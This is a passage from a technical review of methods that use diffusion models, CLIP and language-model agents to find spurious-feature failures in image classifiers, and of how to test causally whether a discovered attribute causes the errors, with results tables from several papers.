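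The most useful results came from comparing CLIP with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. Used as a classifier, CLIP assigns an image to the class whose name has the embedding most similar to the image's. In the images the search found, CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", spoons on wooden tables as "wooden spoon" and a bar in outer space as "space bar". CLIP apparently responds to the words in a class name even when the object is missing. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a Vision Transformer gave similar results, so the errors do not depend on the choice of the second classifier.

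Augustin and colleagues then searched the web collection LAION-5B for real examples. They found many photographs that confirmed the bridge and spoon errors, but few bars in space. The ConvNeXt also gave "waffle iron" a high probability for some real waffles, so that error is not unique to CLIP. The bridge error has the best support, because CLIP mislabels 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges, and those photographs were not selected to show the error.

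A disagreement does not always show which classifier is wrong. When Augustin and colleagues compared the ConvNeXt with a Vision Transformer, the search produced images of empty wine glasses, which the ConvNeXt classified as a goblet and the transformer as red wine. Augustin and colleagues consider both answers wrong, because the images show no object from ImageNet's classes. Like Wei and colleagues' search, DiG-IN misses errors that both classifiers share. A person still has to look at the images and guess what they have in common.

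DiG-IN can also search for images that strongly activate one neuron, meaning one number in the classifier's feature vector. To get a good starting prompt, it uses a vision-language model to list the objects in the five training images that activate the neuron most. The optimised images showed that four neurons in one network, which all seemed to respond to water, each responded to a different kind of water. These images activated the neurons more strongly than any training image did, while images generated from the prompt "water" alone activated some of the neurons only weakly.

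An image generated to strongly activate a neuron can suggest what the neuron detects, but it shows only one pattern when the neuron may respond to many, and a strong response is not a classification error. DiG-IN can also edit real images to produce counterfactuals, which are more useful for testing whether a suspected attribute affects the prediction.

### Misclassified images that keep their class

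A gradient search for classifier errors can change an image's true class, for example by turning a cat into a tiger. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes RiskyDiff, a method meant to prevent this. Its generator takes two inputs, a text embedding of the class name and a CLIP embedding of an image. To choose the image embedding, RiskyDiff fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of the class's validation images and draws random samples from it. A small network trained on the target classifier's validation errors then discards the samples it predicts the classifier would get right.

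At each denoising step, RiskyDiff estimates the final image $\hat x$ and moves towards a higher value of

$$S=\ell\bigl(f(\hat x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,h(\hat x)^{\top}y_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the classifier's loss, which is higher when the classifier gives the correct class y a lower probability. The second measures how well CLIP's embedding of the image, $h(\hat x)$, matches its embedding of the class name. Yu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001. If both embeddings have length one, the second term cannot exceed 0.0001, whereas the loss is 2.3 when the correct class has a probability of 0.1. The class name and image embedding given to the generator therefore probably do more to preserve the class than this term.

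The table shows the share of generated images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff are earlier methods that also use diffusion models. PACS and NICO++ are image datasets with the same classes in several styles or settings.

| Dataset | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff | RiskyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 44.1% | 78.5% |
| ImageNet | 65.1% | 12.5% | 71.5% |
| PACS | 31.2% | 16.4% | 56.9% |
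| NICO++ | 38.6% | 16.5% | 40.2% |

These rates measure classifier errors only if the images still show the intended class. A DenseNet also misclassified 42.6% of the ImageNet images made for the ResNet-50, and a Vision Transformer misclassified 39.0%. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that the failures transfer between models, but wrong labels could also produce this result, because any good classifier would be marked wrong on an image of a tiger labeled "cat".

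The evidence that RiskyDiff's images still show the intended class consists of example images and a retraining experiment. Adding the images to the training data raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.4% to 79.7%, compared with 79.4% for ordinary images from the same generator. On PACS, with training on paintings and testing on photographs, cartoons and sketches, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 81.4% with RiskyDiff's images but fell to 74.2% with AdvDiffuser's.

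Retraining tests label validity only indirectly. RiskyDiff added 12,000 images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-100's training set. If a fifth of the new labels were wrong, they would make up less than 4% of all labels, and the useful images might still improve the classifier overall. Asking people to label a random sample of the new images would test validity directly. RiskyDiff also produces individual failures without describing what they have in common. Images of striped cats that the classifier labels as tigers suggest that stripes cause the error, but someone still has to test that hypothesis.

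### Agents that revise their hypotheses

A language model can propose the attributes to test. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses GPT-4 with a fixed prompt to list candidate attributes for a type of image, such as faces. An agent can also revise its list based on the classifier's responses, as SAIA, built by Li and colleagues, does. SAIA can test an idea in several ways before its final comparison of generated images with and without the suspected attribute.

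SAIA can first run the classifier on real images to get a rough picture of its behaviour, then edit a single image and measure how the classifier's score changes. Editing is a more controlled test than comparing images from different prompts, because the background and the rest of the object should stay roughly the same. The tool that describes what several images have in common has no access to the agent's current hypotheses, so it should be less likely to report an attribute just because it fits them.

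The final comparison still uses generated images, so a hypothesis can pass even if the attribute has no effect in photographs. The evidence would be stronger if the difference also appeared in labelled photographs, as it did for CLIP's viaducts. An agent may also need far fewer images than PromptAttack, but it might never test some combinations, such as an orange minivan in the snow. One way to reduce this risk would be to have the language model list the attributes and then use combinatorial testing to cover every pair or triple of values.

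## Testing whether a discovered attribute causes the failure

Search methods find candidate causes of failure, such as snow, orange paint or a wooden table. A candidate is a cause if changing it, while holding the class and everything else fixed, would change the classifier's error rate.

### The causal claim and two weaker ones

We can describe an image by its class y, the suspected attribute a (1 if present, 0 if absent) and everything else in the scene, u, such as pose, lighting and background. Let x(y, a, u) be the resulting image. The effect of the attribute on the errors of the target classifier f for class y is then

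$$\Delta_y=\mathbb{E}_u\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f(x(y,1,u))\neq y\}-\mathbf{1}\{f(x(y,0,u))\neq y\}\Bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the difference in error between two versions of each scene. If $\Delta_y$ is above zero, the attribute causes failures on class y.

The formula treats each class separately because effects on different classes can cancel out. If a classifier has learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling faces, adding the watermark causes errors on serious faces and prevents some on smiling ones. The effect also depends on which scenes are included in the average. Orange paint led a Vision Transformer to mistake minivans for snowplows in images of minivans from behind in the snow, but the paint's average effect over all street scenes would be tiny. A causal claim should therefore specify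 the class and the kind of scene.

A group of similar errors shows that the errors share an attribute, but not that the attribute causes them. Suppose 60% of a classifier's errors on cats are on photographs that show grass. If 60% of all the cat photographs show grass, the error rate is the same with grass as without it. If only 30% do, the error rate is 3.5 times as high with grass, but the cats on grass may also be farther from the camera, and the distance may be what causes the errors.

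Another weaker claim is that a prompt naming the attribute raises the measured error rate. Here the researcher has changed something, but only the words given to the generator. Several premises have to hold before the difference between two prompts can count as an estimate of $\Delta_y$:

- The images show the class that the prompt names, which is the premise of label validity.
- The attribute is present in the images from one prompt and absent from the others.
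- The rest of the scene varies in the same way under both prompts.
- The difference is not due to chance, or to picking the most extreme of many prompts.
- If the claim is about photographs, the classifier responds to the attribute in them as it does in generated images.

When the second premise fails, the effect usually looks smaller than it is. For example, if the attribute appears in 80% of the images from its own prompt and 20% of those from the plain prompt, the measured difference is 60% of the true one. If label validity or the premise about the rest of the scene fails, the test can show a difference even when the attribute has no effect.

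### When the generator draws the wrong object

Suppose a classifier errs on 0.5% of valid images, whether or not the prompt names the attribute. The generator draws the wrong object in 0.2% of images from the plain prompt and in 3% from the prompt with the attribute. If every wrong object counts as an error, a share w of wrong objects and an error rate e on valid images give a measured error rate of

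$$m=w+(1-w)\,e$$

This is about 0.7% for the plain prompt and 3.5% for the other. The measured rate is five times as high for the second prompt, although the classifier does equally well under both. Assuming a 3% error rate for the generator is not pessimistic, since Wiles and colleagues found that about 4% of Imagen's images from simple prompts did not show the requested class.

Generating more images doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 images per prompt, the classifier would seem to make about 70 errors under the plain prompt and 350 under the other, and the difference would be statistically significant by any test.

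Having people check the images does solve this problem, and they only need to check the ones counted as errors. About 50 of the 70 apparent errors would be genuine, and about 48 of the 350. The checkers should not know which prompt produced an image, because someone who expects the attribute to cause failures may be more willing to accept images with that attribute as valid. Using a second classifier as the checker is riskier. If it makes the same mistakes as the target classifier, it will reject valid images that the target got wrong, and a real effect may disappear.

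### When the added word changes more than the attribute

Suppose that the classifier errs on 2% of dogs that fill the picture and 12% of dogs that look small, with or without snow. If the prompt "a dog" gives 10% small dogs, the error rate is 3%. If the prompt "a dog in the snow" leads the generator to draw wide landscapes with 60% small dogs, the error rate is 8%. Every image shows a dog, and the second prompt does produce snow, but the error rate rises because more of the dogs are small, not because of the snow.

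Comparing dogs of the same size would reveal this, since the error rates within each size are equal. But this only works for properties that somebody has thought to measure. A word in the prompt can also change the pose, the lighting or the breed, and asking for a fly on a flower may change the species of fly.

If real photographs taken in the snow also show smaller dogs, the classifier will do worse in winter whether the cause is snow or size, and a user should know this. The distinction matters when someone tries to fix the classifier, because if size is the cause, training it on close-ups of dogs in the snow would not help.

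### Editing one image with a diffusion model

Instead of comparing images from two prompts, one can edit a single image so that most of the scene stays the same. CLUE does this through a VAE and StylEx through a GAN, while recent methods mostly use diffusion models. A typical method adds some noise to the original image x and removes it in steps, steering the result towards a class y′ that the classifier did not predict. At each step, it estimates the finished image $\hat x$ and moves the partly denoised image $x_t$ in the direction

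$$\nabla_{x_t}\bigl[\log p_f(y'\mid\hat x)-\lambda\,d(\hat x,x)\bigr]$$

The first term, called classifier guidance, raises the probability p that the target classifier gives to y′, while the denoising keeps the result close to the kind of images the diffusion model has learned. The second term penalises the distance d from the original, which may be the total change in pixel values. With two classes, the slope of log p with respect to the difference between the logits is 1 − p. This slope falls from 0.99 when p is 0.01 to 0.1 when p is 0.9, so the push towards y′ weakens as p rises, and the second term then limits further change to the image.

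The amount of noise also controls how similar the edited image is to the original. A little noise hides only the texture, so the method can change fine details but not the layout. More noise lets it change larger features but also makes it more likely to alter the rest of the scene.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods. One of them, ACE, penalises pixel changes and then uses inpainting to minimise the remaining changes. The paper's own experiments use the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that SCE first trains a copy of the target classifier with smoother gradients, because following the original's gradients can flip the prediction without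 changing anything a person would notice. SCE is designed to change one feature at a time, and when it makes a second counterfactual of the same image, it blocks the change it used for the first.

### True and false counterfactuals

Delzer and Bender illustrate the two possible outcomes with a classifier that separates smiling from serious faces and has learned to rely on a watermark. In a true counterfactual of a serious face, the person now smiles, so the new prediction is correct. In a false counterfactual, the watermark becomes bolder but the person is still serious, so the new prediction is wrong.

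The terms are easy to misread because the false counterfactual is the useful one for finding failures. These papers also call the class-defining feature "causal" and the spurious one a "confounder", but in the definition of $\Delta_y$, the watermark is the suspected cause of the errors.

If only the watermark changed, a false counterfactual proves that the watermark changed the prediction for that face. It does not measure how often this happens, because the method searched for a change that would flip the prediction. Estimating $\Delta_y$ would require making the same edit to a random sample of images, including those on which it has no effect. If adding a bold watermark to 200 serious faces caused 18 errors and corrected 4, the estimated effect would be a 7 percentage point increase in the error rate. A separate edit of similar size that should not matter would help check whether editing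 itself confuses the classifier.

Some images do not fit neatly into either type. If an edit changes both the smile and the watermark, the class has changed and the image counts as true, but we can't tell from it which change flipped the prediction. A false counterfactual may also change several irrelevant attributes together. This is especially likely with gender, which appears in a photograph through many features, such as a beard, hairstyle, makeup and chin shape, so "changing gender and nothing else" has no single meaning for an image.

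### Retraining on false counterfactuals

A causal claim also predicts what should happen in training. If a classifier fails because it relies on the watermark, showing it images in which the watermark no longer goes with the label should reduce the failures. Bender and colleagues test this idea with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). For each training image, SCE generates a counterfactual, and a teacher decides whether the class-defining feature has changed. If it has not, the image goes into the training set with its original label, and the classifier is then retrained. (The 2025 paper's text has true counterfactuals added too, with their new label, but its algorithm and the later papers add only the false ones.)

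The teacher can be a person, but the main experiments use an "oracle", another classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. There are five tasks:

- **Squares:** judge whether a small square is dark or bright, when the brightness of the background is correlated with the answer.
- **Smiling:** recognise a smile, when a watermark is correlated with it.
- **Blond hair:** recognise blond hair, when most of the blond people are women.
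- **Tissue:** detect cancer in Camelyon17 tissue slides, when the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis.
- **Follicles:** tell growing follicles in rat ovaries from earlier ones. The number of cell layers defines the class, but growing follicles are usually also larger.

For the first four tasks, the training data consist of 1,000 images with a correlation of 0.96 between the attribute and the class, which means that they agree in 98% of the images. The table gives the average accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the attribute). DiffAug adds images from the same diffusion model without using the classifier to steer them. Group DRO gives more weight in training to groups with high losses. RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for sensitivity to the direction in its features that represents the spurious attribute. The last two methods use the true group labels, which CFKD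 does not need.

| Task | Original classifier | DiffAug | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD does best on every task except tissue. It works even when the attribute matches the class in every training image, because it can generate images with the missing combinations. Methods that reweight existing groups can't work there because the missing combinations have no images to reweight.

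Bender and colleagues included a control in which the teacher accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. This reduced the squares classifier to chance, and they conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, not the extra images. But a random teacher also adds wrong labels to the training data, which would harm a classifier by itself. DiffAug is a better control for the effect of extra images. It made no difference on three of the tasks and little on squares, but on smiling it gave a 12-point improvement, compared with 28 for CFKD.

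CFKD also improved classifiers when the suspected attribute was not correlated with the class, which makes it harder to credit the gains to that attribute. Bender and colleagues suggest that the teacher had corrected a reliance on other, unknown attributes. That may be right, but an oracle teacher trained on additional data can also help the classifier recognise the class better in general.

The choice of counterfactual method also matters. When ACE replaced SCE, average accuracy on smiling rose to 79.4%, almost the same as with SCE, but accuracy on squares and tissue did not improve. The classifiers were relying on the background and the hospital as before, so a failed repair can mean that the generator did not produce useful examples.

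Counterfactuals made after the repair give more specific evidence. SCE had flipped predictions by changing the background of the squares or the size of the follicles, but after the repair it changed the square itself or the cells inside the follicle. Bender and colleagues show this shift with selected images. They also propose measuring the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true, which could quantify the shift, and they use this share to choose the best version of the retrained classifier.

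### The worst group

Accuracy averaged over groups can hide a group on which the classifier still fails. After CFKD, the average accuracy on tissue was 78.7%, but Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study reports only 45.9% for the worst group. They tested the same five tasks and, for all except follicles, added an asymmetric version in which the attribute is correlated with only one of the two classes. The classifiers were trained on 800 images, with only eight from each rare group, but the test sets contained many more images from those groups.

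The table shows accuracy on the worst group. The last column gives the best result among four methods that received the true group labels: Group DRO, RR-ClArC, P-ClArC, and deep feature reweighting (DFR). P-ClArC removes the attribute's direction from the features, and DFR retrains the last layer on groups of equal size.

| Task | Original | CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% |
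| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| Smiling | 7.3% | 51.2% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| Blond hair | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Tissue | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

CFKD improved accuracy for the worst group on eight of the nine tasks, often by a lot, and had the best result on four. On the asymmetric tissue task, average accuracy stayed at 75.4% while accuracy for the worst group fell by six points. Each tissue group has 1,700 test images, so the drop is too large to be due to chance in the test sample. However, Delzer and Bender trained only one original classifier per task, and another might have responded differently.

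On the asymmetric tissue data where CFKD failed, Group DRO, which used the hospital labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%. This suggests that the classifier did depend on the hospital and that CFKD's counterfactuals failed to correct that dependence.

Labels for the spurious attribute are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which computes a heatmap of the pixels or features that influenced each prediction and groups similar heatmaps. For four of the nine tasks, the resulting labels were too poor to use. On follicles, RR-ClArC's average accuracy with SpRAy labels was 68.8%, below the original classifier's 72.5%. Choosing between versions of a classifier was also unreliable, because the validation data contained only two images from each rare group.

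Despite its title, the study is not an independent replication of CFKD. Both of its authors also worked on the 2025 paper, and the two papers report identical average CFKD accuracies on the five settings they share. However, the original follicle classifier's accuracy is 65.9% in the earlier paper and 72.5% in the later one, so the improvement on follicles drops from 18 points to 11.

### Edits with a named direction

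SCE takes about 50 seconds per image, and somebody has to judge every result. Disentangled diffusion autoencoders (DiDAE), which Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, introduced in January, are much faster and determine in advance which attribute each edit should change. A frozen network such as CLIP turns the image into an embedding z. A "dictionary" provides directions $v_k$ in the embedding space, each of which should ideally correspond to one attribute. If a linear score $w^{\top}z$ approximates the target classifier, the edit

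$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}\,v_k$$

reverses the sign of the score by moving along a single direction. A diffusion model then decodes z′ into an image. It starts from a noise code computed from the original, which should preserve whatever the embedding does not describe.

If the classifier hardly uses a direction, $w^{\top}v_k$ is small and the edit becomes very large. For a score of 1, the step has length 4 if $w^{\top}v_k$ is 0.5, but length 200 if it is 0.01, which takes the edit far outside anything the decoder has learned. The October 2026 version, presented in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), instead moves to the highest or lowest value that the direction takes in validation images.

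In the January experiments, retraining on DiDAE's counterfactuals raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% on squares, but only from 74.3% to 78.3% on blond hair, where DFR reached 77.5%. (The same paper states elsewhere that the method closed 20.4% of the gap to perfect accuracy on blond hair, which would mean an accuracy of 79.5%.) DiDAE produced up to 64 counterfactuals per second.

The October paper mainly reports gain, which is the share of the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100% that the repair closes. On squares, DiDAE's gain was 77%, compared with 91% for SCE. DiDAE did better than SCE on blond hair (36% against 23%) and tissue (35% against 22%). However, the SCE figures for these two tasks come from a single run, and DiDAE's gain on tissue had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs.

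Many of DiDAE's edits to faces did not flip the classifier's prediction, even when the intended change was clearly visible. Bender and colleagues explain that the classifier relied on both hair colour and gender. Suppose blond hair and being a woman each add 2 to its score, while dark hair and being a man each subtract 2. Changing a blond woman to a blond man then lowers the score from 4 to 0, the decision threshold, so the prediction could go either way. An attribute can therefore have a large influence without flipping a prediction on its own, and a test that only counts flips will miss some causes.

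### From thousands of directions to a few suspects

The October version can also search a large dictionary for attributes that a classifier uses. It selects directions that help predict the classifier's score, then edits images along each direction, decodes them and runs the real classifier on the results. An edit counts as a verified flip if the prediction changes and the new image's embedding has moved in the intended direction.

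Decoding the images changes the ranking substantially. Bender and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. They selected its training images so that fireboats were spraying water and lifeboats were not. A direction labelled "hertfordshire" flipped the approximate score for 309 images, but only 4 of these flips were verified. The water jet had 92 verified flips, more than any other direction.

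For an unmanipulated classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the search identified railway tracks as an attribute, with 40 verified flips. However, the edits often changed the whole scene instead of adding tracks to it. The direction seems to represent a view down the middle of a railway line, often with no car, and the classifier labels such an empty track a freight car. These images violate both premises, since the object being classified has disappeared and much besides the tracks has changed. They may well reveal a real shortcut, but they do not show that adding tracks to a picture of a passenger car would cause an error.

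Retraining on the suspicious directions raised average group accuracy for the railway cars from 96.4% to 97.2%, which Bender and colleagues describe as removing a fifth of the remaining error. But the original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Classifying that freight car correctly would raise the average over the four groups by 0.9 points, more than the whole improvement.

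The fireboat result is stronger. Average accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, mostly because of improvement on images without a water jet, which should be hardest for a classifier that relied on the jet. Accuracy on these images rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, compared with 98.8% to 99.3% on images with a jet. The difference is less striking as a share of errors. Retraining removed about 71% of the errors on images without a jet and 42% of the errors on images with one, so some of the benefit was evidently not specific to the jet.

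### Why a successful repair is not proof

A successful repair supports a causal claim because the claim predicts that the repair will work. If the classifier did not rely on the water jet, there would be little reason to expect training on images with altered jets to help most with boats that have no jet. But a repair can also work without removing the cause of the failure, so its success doesn't prove the claim.

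Counterexamples may help by adding training data or by passing on information about the class from the teacher model. They may also reduce the classifier's reliance on a different attribute that changed along with the suspected one. If an edit meant to change gender also removes makeup, the retrained classifier may do better on blond men because it no longer relies on makeup. Retraining also changes the classifier's weights. The retrained classifier's success shows that training on these images can avoid the failure, whereas $\Delta_y$ concerns the original classifier's errors.

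A better control would be to retrain the original classifier on the same number of images from the same generator, with correct labels but with a different attribute changed. If the suspected attribute causes the failure, its counterexamples should improve performance on the worst group more than the control images do, and the difference should appear on real photographs across several training runs. None of the four papers reports exactly this comparison.

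The result of an intervention also depends on whether it edits the embedding or the image. In their projection experiments, Bender and colleagues removed the spurious attribute's direction from CLIP's embeddings and retrained a linear classifier on them. On blond hair, this closed 23% of the gap to perfect accuracy, while retraining on counterfactual images closed 71%. They suggest that the embedding represents the same attribute in several directions, so removing one leaves the attribute available to the classifier. A small effect from editing the embedding is therefore poor evidence that the attribute has little effect.

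For some attributes, researchers can test the original classifier on real images without a generator. A laboratory can scan the same tissue slide on two hospitals' machines, and a photographer can photograph the same fireboat with its water jet on and off. These pairs keep the class and nearly everything else fixed, so the difference in errors between the two versions directly estimates $\Delta_y$.
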